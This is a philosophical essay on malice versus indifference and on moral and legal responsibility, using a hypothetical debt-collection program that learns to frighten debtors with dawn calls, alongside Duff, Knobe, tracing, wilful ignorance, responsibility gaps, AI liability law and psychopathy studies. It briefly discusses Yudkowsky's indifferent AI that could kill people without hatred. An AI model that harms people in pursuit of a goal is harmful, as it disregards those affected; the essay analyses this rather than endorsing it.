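Antony Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), proposes a test of failure, by which an agent intends an effect if she would consider her action a failure without it. He imagines a teacher who would like to hurt a student, Pat, and whose job requires him to fail her essay. The teacher expects the grade to hurt her and is glad of it. But if Pat shrugs it off, he has still given the essay the grade it deserved, so his action has not failed. By Duff's test, her hurt would have been a welcome side-effect that he did not intend.

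By this test, a manager who picks plan A for the money and enjoys the complaints does not intend the distress. The test concerns what she was trying to do on this occasion, so she may still be a malicious person who would have paid to cause the distress if it had cost less.

The test is harder to apply to means, because an agent can reach her goal without them. Someone sends a begging letter in which she pretends to be a poor widow, and the recipient sees through it but sends money anyway. Duff says the sender still intended to deceive, even though she got what she wanted without doing so, because the test applies to what she believed when she sent the letter. She thought the money would come only if the lie worked. In the same way, a manager who thinks plan C works by frightening people intends to frighten them, even if they turn out to pay for some other reason.

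But she need not be malicious. If a fourth plan recovered 140 and distressed nobody, the indifferent manager would switch to it, because the fear was only a way of getting money. The malicious manager, with a weight of −1, would stay with plan C, because she values it at 150 (120 for the money and 30 for the distress) and the fourth plan at 140.

Duff was writing about people, not software, but his test gives no reason to say that the program intends distress as a means. The test depends on the agent's own beliefs, and the program doesn't represent distress. It has only detected that payments tend to follow early calls. The plan works because of fear, but the program has no expectation about fear that could turn out to be wrong.

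Now suppose the programmers add a forecast of distress and use it to improve the forecast of payments. The program then favours plan C because it predicts that people will be frightened, and it would drop the plan if fear stopped increasing payments. This has the structure of using harm as a means, even though *w* is still zero. Whether the forecast amounts to a belief is the sort of question on which Véliz and Semler disagree. Either way, adding information about a harm can make a program worse if the program has no reason to avoid that harm.

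### "I don't care at all"

Under the original plan A, the indifferent manager does not intend the distress, but it would be odd to say she caused it unintentionally. Duff distinguishes intending an effect from bringing it about intentionally. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will mark the snow. Normally we wouldn't say he marked it intentionally, but we might if there was a reason to leave it alone, such as someone being about to photograph it. Duff thinks this is because calling an effect intentional means holding the agent answerable for it. The walker has nothing to answer for if there was no reason to leave the snow unmarked.

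The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2003. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped the environment intentionally.

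The result has held up well. Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the story to nearly 8,000 people and reported the results in 2018. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how intentional the effect was, participants gave the harm an average of about 5.3 and the help about 2.2.

The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, so his indifference alone can't explain why people judge them differently. Duff's account, published 13 years before the experiment, would explain it. Only the harm gave the chairman a reason to hold back, so he had to answer only for the harm. Another explanation is that people disapprove of the chairman and their disapproval distorts their view of what he was doing. If so, a jury could make the same mistake. The percentages fit both explanations, and under either one, "I don't care" does not work as an excuse. But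 the story doesn't test omission, because the vice-president told the chairman what would happen.

### Six kinds of immorality

Philosophers have also classified wrongdoing by what the agent believes about right and wrong. Aristotle suggested two basic types, wickedness and moral weakness. In *Immorality*, Milo (1984) argues that there are at least six. They fall into pairs, and the two types in each pair involve the same flaw in the agent but differ in whether she believes her act is wrong.

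| What is wrong with the agent | She believes the act is wrong | She does not believe it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bad preferences | Preferential wickedness | Perverse wickedness |
| Lack of self-control | Moral weakness | Moral negligence |
| Lack of moral concern | Moral indifference | Amorality |

A preferentially wicked person knows she is doing wrong but prefers what she gains by it. A perversely wicked person has bad principles and thinks she is doing right, as Himmler did. Moral negligence is failing to take enough care to see that an act is wrong, and the unthinking manager is probably negligent in this way.

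Malice falls under more than one category. A malicious manager may know that frightening people is wrong and prefer to do it, or she may believe that people who don't pay deserve it. Indifference also falls under more than one category, because moral indifference here requires a belief that the act is wrong. The manager who has read the complaints and gives them no weight is morally indifferent only if she also thinks she is doing wrong. If she has no moral view of the matter, she is closer to amorality.

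Milo counts amorality as one way a person can be immoral. His classification is less helpful for deciding whether a program can be immoral. A lack of moral concern is a defect in someone who could have had such concern, and it is unclear that the lender's program has this defect any more than a calculator does.

### How the law grades fault

Criminal law has to distinguish similar states of mind because they can determine which crime someone has committed. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for state laws, has four grades of fault. Upsetting people is not usually a crime, so the last column only shows which grade would apply to the lender's managers if it were.

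| Grade | How the person stands to the harm | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is her conscious object | The malicious manager who chooses plan C |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that she will cause it | The indifferent manager |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | A manager who suspects that the calls upset people and carries on |
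| Negligence | She ought to be aware of such a risk and isn't | The unthinking manager |

None of these grades requires hatred. A manager who frightens people only to make them pay still acts with the purpose of frightening them. The program falls below the lowest grade because there is nothing it ought to have been aware of.

In homicide law, indifference can sometimes take the place of intention. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Scots law similarly treats a killing as murder if it shows "wicked recklessness". Under the English doctrine of implied malice, someone who means only to injure a person seriously, but kills him, is guilty of murder. "Malice" is broader here than in ordinary speech, because the killer may bear his victim no ill will.

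Lawyers disagree about whether someone can be reckless about a risk she never noticed. In the orthodox English view she can't, because she did not choose to take it. Duff disagrees. Like Smith on the forgotten birthday, he thinks a lapse can show how little someone cares, as when a bridegroom forgets his wedding while in the pub with his friends. Duff calls this practical indifference, and he finds it in a Scottish robber who killed his victim by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. For Duff, even if the robber did not notice that the blow might be fatal, his failure to notice showed how little the man's life mattered to him.

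Duff does not think that every failure to notice is like this. A sailor called Faulkner lit a match while stealing rum from his ship's store and burned the ship down. Duff considers him grossly negligent, not reckless, partly because the fire also endangered his own life. The House of Lords went further in *Caldwell* (1981), holding that a person could be reckless simply by giving no thought to an obvious risk. Under that rule, a court held that a 14-year-old girl of limited intelligence could be reckless in burning down a shed, even if she would not have seen the danger had she thought about it. Duff objected that the rule confuses stupidity with not caring, and the House of Lords abandoned it in 2003.

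Duff's own test is to ask how else the person could have failed to notice, if not because she didn't care. That is easy to answer for the robber and much harder for a manager with a spreadsheet. But Duff is right that omission and indifference are not always separate. An agent whose *w* is zero has no reason to find out what *H* is, unless it affects the money. A lender that doesn't care about distress won't spend anything on measuring it. After a few years its managers may truthfully say they didn't know about the distress, but their indifference will have caused their ignorance.

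### Whether malice is always worse

A fair comparison of malice and indifference has to hold the harm constant. Duff separates the seriousness of a harm from the agent's degree of fault for it. Killing is worse than wounding because death is a more serious harm than injury, whereas murder is worse than manslaughter because the murderer is more fully responsible for the death.

Duff imagines two drivers who speed towards a man in the road. Both know they may kill him, and both hope he will get out of the way. One wants to frighten him by putting his life in danger, while the other is in a hurry. Duff thinks that if the man dies, the first driver should be guilty of murder and the second of a lesser crime, because the first was trying to endanger him.

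A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, sees no intrinsic difference between a harm that someone intends and one that she merely foresees. Other people accept that the first driver is more to blame but deny that she did anything more wrong. *Is Intent Constitutive of Wrongdoing?* (2011) describes the conventional view as being that wrongdoing can be defined without reference to anyone's state of mind, which affects only culpability, and presents Duff as challenging this. Duff's view has some intuitive support, since we might say that the first driver attacked the man and the second did not. But the man might reasonably feel that being treated as worth less than a few minutes of somebody's time is as bad as being attacked.

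The decision rule suggests a further reason to think malice is worse than indifference. An indifferent agent fails to count distress against a plan. A malicious agent has the same failing, but she also counts the distress in the plan's favour, so she seems to have two faults where the indifferent agent has one.

This is a good argument if each agent treats everyone alike, but people rarely do. Suppose a manager discovers that one of the lender's 10,000 customers once cheated her mother out of her savings. She has him called at dawn and enjoys it. For everyone else she chooses the gentlest plan she can afford. Another manager gives no weight to any customer's distress. The first manager is malicious towards one man, for a reason most people could understand, but the second seems worse even though she bears nobody ill will. Malice is usually worse than indifference towards the same person,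 other things being equal, but a malicious agent isn't always worse than an indifferent one.

### Blame and danger

Which agent is more dangerous is a separate question. If a malicious agent and an indifferent one have the same plans and information, the indifferent agent chooses the plan that makes the most money. The malicious agent chooses a different plan only if the extra distress it causes makes up for the lost money, so it never chooses a plan with less distress than the indifferent agent's.

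In practice, the malicious manager and the program rarely have the same plans to choose from. Suppose she handles 20 accounts and the program handles 200,000. If each of her customers suffers three times as much as each of the program's, the program still causes over 3,000 times as much distress in total, but nobody would call it 3,000 times as blameworthy.

Agents also respond differently to attempts to stop them. The regulator's fine of £2,000 a unit moved the indifferent manager from plan A to plan B. With the original figures, it would move the malicious manager only from C to A, which would then score 90 for her, against 88 for B and 55 for C. The program would also stay on A until the fines appeared in its data. Until then, it would cause customers as much distress as the malicious manager and five times as much as the indifferent one. If the regulator banned early calls instead, the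 program would stop making them as soon as somebody changed its settings, whereas the malicious manager would start looking for another way to upset people.

Courts don't always separate blame from danger. Godman and Jefferson note that courts often treat psychopathic traits as a reason for a heavier sentence, though many philosophers think the same traits make a person less blameworthy. Stephen Morse, a legal scholar they discuss, would excuse people with severe psychopathy from blame but still let the state confine them through civil commitment, which is detention without a criminal conviction. Godman and Jefferson answer that blame can also have useful effects. It reaffirms the norms people care about, and there is some evidence that consistently holding people with psychopathic traits to account improves their behavior, if not their moral understanding. These effects may be a good reason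 to express blame, but they don't show that people with psychopathic traits deserve it.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a well-known description of danger without malice. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but it could find another use for the atoms in your body. Such an AI's decision rule gives human welfare neither negative nor positive weight. The AI might know what it is doing to people and give it no weight, or it might have no representation of their welfare, and the people would die in either case. Developers can also train AI models to behave with hostility, but Yudkowsky's point is that an AI could be deadly without it.

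It is less clear what kind of evil this would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes a traditional division between moral evils, which result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, and natural evils, such as hurricanes, which don't. If Yudkowsky's AI is not a moral agent, the deaths it causes are natural evils, unless they also result from a person's intentions or negligence.

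## Who answers for an agent built without moral considerations

An agent may be unable to consider morality because someone made it that way, and sometimes that someone is the agent itself. Suppose a manager at the lender finds that picturing the customers makes her too lenient. Every morning, before she sets the call schedule, she takes a pill that stops her thinking about anyone's feelings until the evening. When she sets the schedule, she is no more able to consider distress than the program is, but hardly anyone would excuse her.

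Tracing explains why. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a party and, driving home, runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow to avoid it. But he controlled whether he got drunk, and everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers, so his blame for the accident traces back to the drinking. The manager's blame for the calls traces back to the pill in the same way.

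Tracing requires foresight as well as control, and Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that the foresight is often missing. One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off a group of long-time employees rudely, without noticing it. At 15 he had decided that girls liked jerks, and he trained himself to become one. Jeff seems blameworthy for how he treated the employees, yet no 15-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs or how he would handle them. Vargas thinks we must either give up tracing, rethink what people need to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

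Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't need to foresee the layoffs. It is enough that he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, just as a drunk driver doesn't need to know whom he will hit. This seems right about Jeff, but what a person can foresee must be definite enough to count against the choice. Anyone who learns to drive can foresee that she may hurt somebody one day, and that doesn't make her to blame for every accident she has. An attributionist can blame Jeff without appealing to his choice at 15, because his rudeness as an adult already shows how little he thinks of the people he is laying off.

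### Choosing not to know

A manager who wants to avoid thinking about the customers can choose not to ask about them. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a chief executive who suspects that his middle managers are faking the emissions tests on the company's cars. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again.

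Sarch, following most American courts, defines a person as wilfully ignorant of something if she seriously suspects it and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out. The unthinking manager is not wilfully ignorant, because she suspected nothing. Someone who means to look into a suspicion but forgets is not wilfully ignorant either.

Criminal courts often treat wilfully ignorant people as if they had known. The usual justification, the equal culpability thesis, is that they are as much to blame as people who did know. Sarch thinks we have to compare each defendant with someone exactly like him except for having the knowledge, because people who knowingly do wrong vary so much in how much blame they deserve. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud knows about the fraud but deserves little blame. A slightly lazy accountant who doesn't know about it might deserve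 as much blame as she does, but it would be absurd to convict him as though he had known.

According to Greenberg, in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch accepts the thesis only where a person's suspicion gives her a duty to inform herself reasonably and she culpably violates it. A manager who suspects that some customers are ill violates no such duty if she does not look at their medical records, because she has no right to see them. The chief executive violated his duty when he refused to investigate, and this added to an earlier fault, since he had already been reckless in letting the cars go on sale while he suspected fraud. Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, reports Sarch's claim that two such faults combined are equivalent to knowledge.

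It isn't obvious that suspecting a harm and choosing not to check is always as bad as knowing about it. Suppose two managers each think there is a 40% chance that a new schedule will terrify customers, and each turns down a free survey that would settle the question. The first would have used the schedule whatever the survey found, so she seems as bad as if she had known. The second avoids the survey because a bad result would make her stop. She cares about the customers a little, though not enough to find out how they are, and she seems somewhat less bad than a manager who knew and carried on.

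Greenberg suggests a simpler explanation of why wilful ignorance is no excuse. Ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. If you drive over a neighbour's dog that was asleep under your car, you did it because you didn't know the dog was there. But a shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking about them buys them for the profit, not because he doesn't know they are stolen. This explanation fits the manager who would have gone ahead anyway, but not the one who would have stopped, because her ignorance is part of the reason she carried on. To blame her, we still have to trace her responsibility back to her refusal of the survey.

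Keeping oneself ignorant can therefore be about as bad as knowing and not caring, but it isn't malice. Sarch argues that no form of culpable ignorance can by itself substitute for purpose.

### Companies with no room for a moral question

Sarch also applies his theory to companies. If employees culpably keep their colleagues from finding something out, he thinks the law may treat the company as having known it. This raises the question of whether a company can deserve blame at all. Thomas Donaldson argued in *Corporations and Morality* (1982) that a company is a moral agent only if its decision-making can use moral reasons and can control its policies and rules as well as its individual acts. The lender would meet both conditions if its board could drop a profitable schedule because it frightened people, and then rewrite the collection policy.

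Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, it is appropriate to hold a group responsible for a choice if:

- the group is an agent and the choice is morally significant;
- it has the understanding and the evidence to make moral judgements about the options;
- it has the control it needs to choose between them.

A group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects, which is one reason to consider the group as well as its members. Suppose the lender's three directors vote separately on whether a schedule is lawful, whether customers can afford it and whether the lender needs the money. The lender's rule is to adopt the schedule if the result of each vote is yes.

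| Director | Lawful? | Bearable? | Needed? | Would adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Moore | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the lender adopts a schedule that all three directors would have turned down. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe the same pattern, known as the discursive dilemma, in a committee considering job candidates. They note that it is hard to hold any one person responsible for the result. If the lender can't be responsible either, perhaps nobody is responsible for the schedule.

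List and Pettit's condition about moral judgement leaves a loophole. Suppose the lender's founders wrote into its constitution that the board may discuss only profits and legal limits. No director could propose a motion about distress, so the lender could not judge whether distressing people is wrong. It would fail the condition and escape responsibility because its founders designed it badly.

Tracing closes part of the loophole. If an ordinary lender's board adopted this restriction last year, the lender gave up its ability to make moral judgements, like the manager with the pill. But a lender founded with the restriction never had that ability, so tracing leads not to the lender but to its founders, who may have died or sold their shares long ago.

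In a 2007 article, "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit offers another answer, that holding a group responsible can help make it responsible. Parents treat teenagers as responsible before they fully are, which helps the teenagers become responsible. If customers and newspapers blame the lender, its members have a reason to change its constitution and let the board discuss what the lender does to people. This has some chance of working because the lender's staff and directors already understand the complaint.

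Pettit's answer gives the public a good reason to blame the company, but it doesn't show that the company deserved blame for what it did before it changed. The argument that blame improves people with psychopathic traits has the same limitation. The company might also learn the wrong lesson from blame: after a year of bad publicity, the board could add "reputation" to the list of things it may discuss, and the lender would then be like the indifferent manager when the regulator began to fine her.

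### Taking the moral question out of each job

An organisation can lose sight of moral questions even if no rule forbids discussing them. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that bureaucracies remove these questions by dividing up the work. Each person does a small part and rarely sees what the work leads to. They feel responsible for doing their part well, and this technical responsibility replaces concern about what the work is for. Bauman remarked that workers in a napalm factory would not think themselves responsible for burned babies. He later called the process adiaphorisation, from a theological term for matters that are neither good nor bad.

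At the lender, one team might forecast payments, another run the phone system, a third write the scripts and a fourth check the number of calls against the legal limit. The forecasters never phone anyone, and the people who talk to customers didn't choose when to call, so everyone involved can truthfully say that harassing people isn't their job.

Public offices limit individual judgement on purpose. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes Max Weber's ideal official, who carries out an order as though he agreed with it. In exchange, he takes little or no blame for it, as long as he follows the rules and someone above him answers to the public. This can be good, since few people would want a tax inspector to set their bill by his own conscience.

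But Schmitz and Bryson also draw on Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services are stable partly because officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing. So Bauman seems to have described a strong tendency in bureaucracies, not a universal one. Someone who can see what her small task contributes to is still responsible for it, even if other people have tasks too.

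*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) describes how decisions about benefits, student loans and speeding fines have moved from officials who met the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policies into code. An official can sometimes make an exception for the person in front of her. If the programmer left a consideration out, it is missing from every case, and the official at the desk may be unable to add it.

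### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible. The argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning while people use it can act on rules that nobody wrote, and neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict what it will do.
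3. So it is sometimes unfair to hold either of them responsible.
4. The machine can't be responsible in their place.
5. So sometimes nobody is.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought that society could avoid it only by doing without such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The gap differs from the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them, whereas in Matthias's cases everyone may have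 done their job properly.

Fischer and Tognazzini's reply about Jeff can also be made against the second step. A lender that tells a program to find whatever brings in the most money may not foresee the particular schedule the program finds, but the lender can foresee that some profitable ways of collecting debts are nasty. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf similarly held designers strongly responsible even for programs that rewrite their own rules. This reply probably covers most commercial software, though it works less well for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

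Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about military robots in 2015, proposed that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Victims could then demand an explanation and compensation from that person. But volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If a director promises to answer for a program and it then does something no one could have foreseen, she owes the customers what she promised, but it would be inappropriate to resent her for what the program did.

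Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain it, no official who answers to the public for it, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next one. An organisation can close the last three even if the first stays open. Leaving the first open may not matter much, since people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

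Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B knows what A has done. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible for the fish dying only if it could have guaranteed that they lived. If A dumps its pollutant, neither factory is responsible, because A couldn't have stopped B from killing the fish and B can't save them once A has acted. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died, so A is responsible for the gap.

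They prove that when agents act one after another, once each, someone is always responsible at some such level. At the lender, this might be the director who bought a learning program and gave nobody the job of checking it. But their definition depends only on what an agent could have prevented, not on what it knew, so it can identify a person who ought to explain why nobody was in charge but who may not be to blame.

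### Five designers of the same program

Any of five designers could have written the lender's original program, which had no variable for distress, and the code would be identical in each case.

| Designer | Why distress is missing | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | She wants debtors to suffer. She expects the program to find that frightened people pay sooner, and leaves distress out so that nothing will stop it from exploiting this | Malice |
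| Indifferent | She expects the same result and doesn't care. A distress variable would take another week's work | Indifference |
| Wilfully ignorant | She suspects that the calls will frighten people and cancels the trial that would have shown it | About as bad as indifference, if Sarch is right |
| Negligent | It never occurs to her, though a trial with a few households would have made it obvious | Negligence |
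| Faultless | She wrote the program for calls to companies' accounts departments, where a phone that rings at dawn disturbs nobody. Years later the lender uses it on households without telling her | None |

The negligent designer is in much the same position as the unthinking manager, so Rosen would excuse her unless she had acted against her own better judgement at some point. The faultless designer isn't to blame on any of the views discussed so far. But that doesn't create a responsibility gap, because someone at the lender decided to use her program on people in their homes. There would be a gap only if everyone involved had been as careful as she was.

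Nobody could tell from the code which designer wrote it. An investigator would have to read the designer's emails and test plans, and find out what she did when the first complaints arrived. If the faultless designer later hears what the lender is doing, could easily stop it and ignores it, she is at fault from then on.

Blaming the designer doesn't settle how to judge the program. The program is the same in all five cases, so if it is evil in one, or only dangerous, the same is true in the others. A designer's malice doesn't make the program malicious. Blaming one agent also doesn't reduce another's blame. JoJo's father is to blame for how he raised his son, but whether JoJo is also to blame depends on JoJo himself. If the program could grasp moral reasons, it and its designer might both be at fault.

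Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though he allows that some kinds of design might provide it. He thinks the most promising way to get artificial moral agents is to let them evolve. Talbert would presumably dispute the general claim about design, since he blames Beth for acting on values that brainwashers gave her. Even if Gudmunsen is right, being designed counts against the program's responsibility whether its designer was malicious or careful, so the verdict on the program is still the same in all five cases.

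### How the law avoids the question of the program's mind

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. If a lender could avoid them by replacing its manager with a program, it would have a good reason to do so. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as agents that act on behalf of people, create risks and have no intentions of their own. They propose two ways to remove the lender's incentive. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, whatever they intended.

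Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that produces a false list of crimes by a real person. It makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious, or whether it checked its sources as a journalist should. They think a badly designed product is a better comparison. A court would weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, and ask whether the company chose the training material carefully, tested the model and filtered out harmful answers. For the lender's program, a court could ask whether a reasonable designer would have included a limit on early calls.

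This proposal would sometimes make the law stricter about programs than about people. Unreasonable design would be enough for liability even where a person would be liable only for harming someone knowingly or on purpose. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for instance, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that someone accused of making threats online understood their threatening character, partly so that other people would not be afraid to speak. A program has no liberty to protect and no such fear, but the people liable for its mistakes have both. A small developer might drop a useful product because she can't tell what a court will consider reasonable. This worry is serious if the penalty is prison, but less so if it is compensation that she can insure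 against.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for certain kinds of damage that a defect causes, without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. This includes medically recognised harm to someone's psychological health. A customer whom the calls made ill might therefore have a claim, while one who only lost sleep and dreaded the phone probably would not. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

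Under the directive, the test is whether the program was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so it makes no difference to the claim whether the designer was malicious, indifferent or negligent. The faultless designer's employer would have a good defence, because the program was safe for calling offices.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that product liability suits machines that do no ethical reasoning. If a robot floor cleaner of this kind pushes a toddler down the stairs, any blame falls on people, such as the developers or the parents who left the robot unsupervised. They think product liability works less well for a machine that makes ethical decisions, because a bad decision would no longer prove that the machine was defective. The lender's program makes no ethical decisions, so this problem doesn't apply to it for now.

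*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would let courts weigh a list of factors and treat an AI system's actions as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks legal personhood is the wrong thing to argue about. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Even the lender whose board may not discuss distress has directors whom a judge can summon, but an AI agent may have no identifiable person in that position.

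### Responsibility that disappears into a program

Schmitz and Bryson argue that treating AI systems as moral agents in public offices would make it harder to see who is responsible. They call the result an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistakenly credited something with moral agency. If a benefits office says that the system refused a claim, and everyone accepts the system as the decision-maker, nobody asks who chose the system or who should have checked it.

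Schmitz and Bryson deny that the system is a moral agent mainly because engineers who build a program to respond to penalties can just as easily remove the response. Officials can't simply stop caring about their jobs, liberty and reputations, so the threat of losing these things helps to keep them honest. Schmitz and Bryson therefore see little point in Floridi and Sanders's talk of censuring programs, and say that one might as well claim that swatting a fly holds it responsible.

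This is a good argument against giving a program an official's job and relying on penalties to control it. It is weaker as an argument that no program could be a moral agent, because a dying man with nothing left to lose may still know that he is doing wrong. Schmitz and Bryson can reply that by "moral agent" they mean something that society should hold to account to maintain or improve itself. But then they have answered a question about how to run an office and left open Semler's question about what a program could understand.

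They propose three rules for public offices. Responsibility must always be traceable to a human being, the staff who use a system must be able to check that it is working properly, and an office should not adopt a system that makes it less legitimate or less able to look after the public in the long run. The rule about checking matters because an office can name a responsible person who has no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the lender hires a clerk to approve 3,000 of the program's schedules in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than ten seconds for each. When a customer complains, the lender can name her as the person who approved the calls, but whoever gave her so little time is more responsible than she is.

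## What psychopaths and AI systems are found to lack

Philosophers stipulate that the idealised psychopath cannot see another person's pain as a reason, but someone has to find out whether this is true of an actual person. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. They score each of its 20 items, such as impulsivity, lying and lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 25 or 30 out of 40, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* A high score shows that someone has behaved callously, but not whether he is unable to grasp moral reasons or just ignores them.

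### Talking in class and pulling hair

The best-known evidence of an inability comes from a test that psychologists first used on children. The tester describes something a child did wrong and asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Levy reports that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but pulling someone's hair is still wrong. Psychologists call the rule about talking conventional and the rule about hair moral. They also ask how serious each act is and why it is wrong, and people tend to explain moral wrongs by what happens to the victim.

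James Blair (1995) gave the test to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic patients were much worse at separating the two kinds of rule, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often. Many claims that psychopaths do not understand morality are based on this result.

But contrary to that claim, they tended to say that nothing was acceptable, even talking in class, no matter who allowed it. If they thought hitting was wrong only because of a rule, they should have said it was fine once the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so they would get out sooner. Levy notes that the answers could also mean that psychopaths think every rule is a moral one.

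Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 prisoners a list of wrongs and told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, so the prisoners could not just call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the list, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy score did.

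Levy reasonably objects that Blair asked his patients what they thought was wrong, whereas the prisoners had to say what most people would think. Levy's anthropologist could do well on the prisoners' task without sharing any of the beliefs. The prisoners also knew that half the items belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, did somewhat worse, as one would expect if they were working out other people's views by intelligence alone. So Aharoni and colleagues showed that psychopathic prisoners can learn which acts other people call moral wrongs, but not that the prisoners agree with those judgments.

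The test also wrongly groups together several things that can occur separately. Pinching someone hurts a victim but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour, and boxers can give each other permission to punch. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, also thinks a psychopath can't be responsible for ignoring certain reasons, but he doesn't base his case on Blair's experiments. In his view, psychopaths lack the capacity to see other people as valuable, and this lack is mainly emotional. Someone with that deficit might still answer every question about the classroom correctly.

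### Trolleys and footbridges

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In a well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the first dilemma, they can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, they can push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the push worse.

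In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were less willing to do harm with their own hands than from a distance, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers had also given the men a standard stress test, in which the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. They concluded that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but don't care about the difference.

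The results support this less well than the title suggests. With only 14 psychopaths, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The psychopaths were more willing than the comparison groups to hurt someone by hand in eight of the 11 dilemmas where doing so would benefit other people. Also, the question the men answered, "Would you do it?", is about what they would do, not what is right.

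That difference in wording seems to matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study of 102 students who answered both kinds of question about the same dilemmas. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to say they would harm one person to save others, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. The slogan that psychopaths know and don't care fits these results better than it fits Cima and colleagues' own data, because these results show a gap between judging and choosing. But the students' traits were measured by a self-report questionnaire, and few of them would have had a clinical diagnosis.

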